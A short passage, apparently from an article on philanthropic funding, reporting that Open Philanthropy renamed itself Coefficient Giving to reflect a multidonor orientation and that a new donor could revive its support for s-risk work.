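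Large funders are looking for more donors too. Berger explains that Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly to reflect its "growing multidonor orientation". If one of its new donors cared about s-risks, the organization could support the field again even if Moskovitz and Cari Tuna kept their current priorities.
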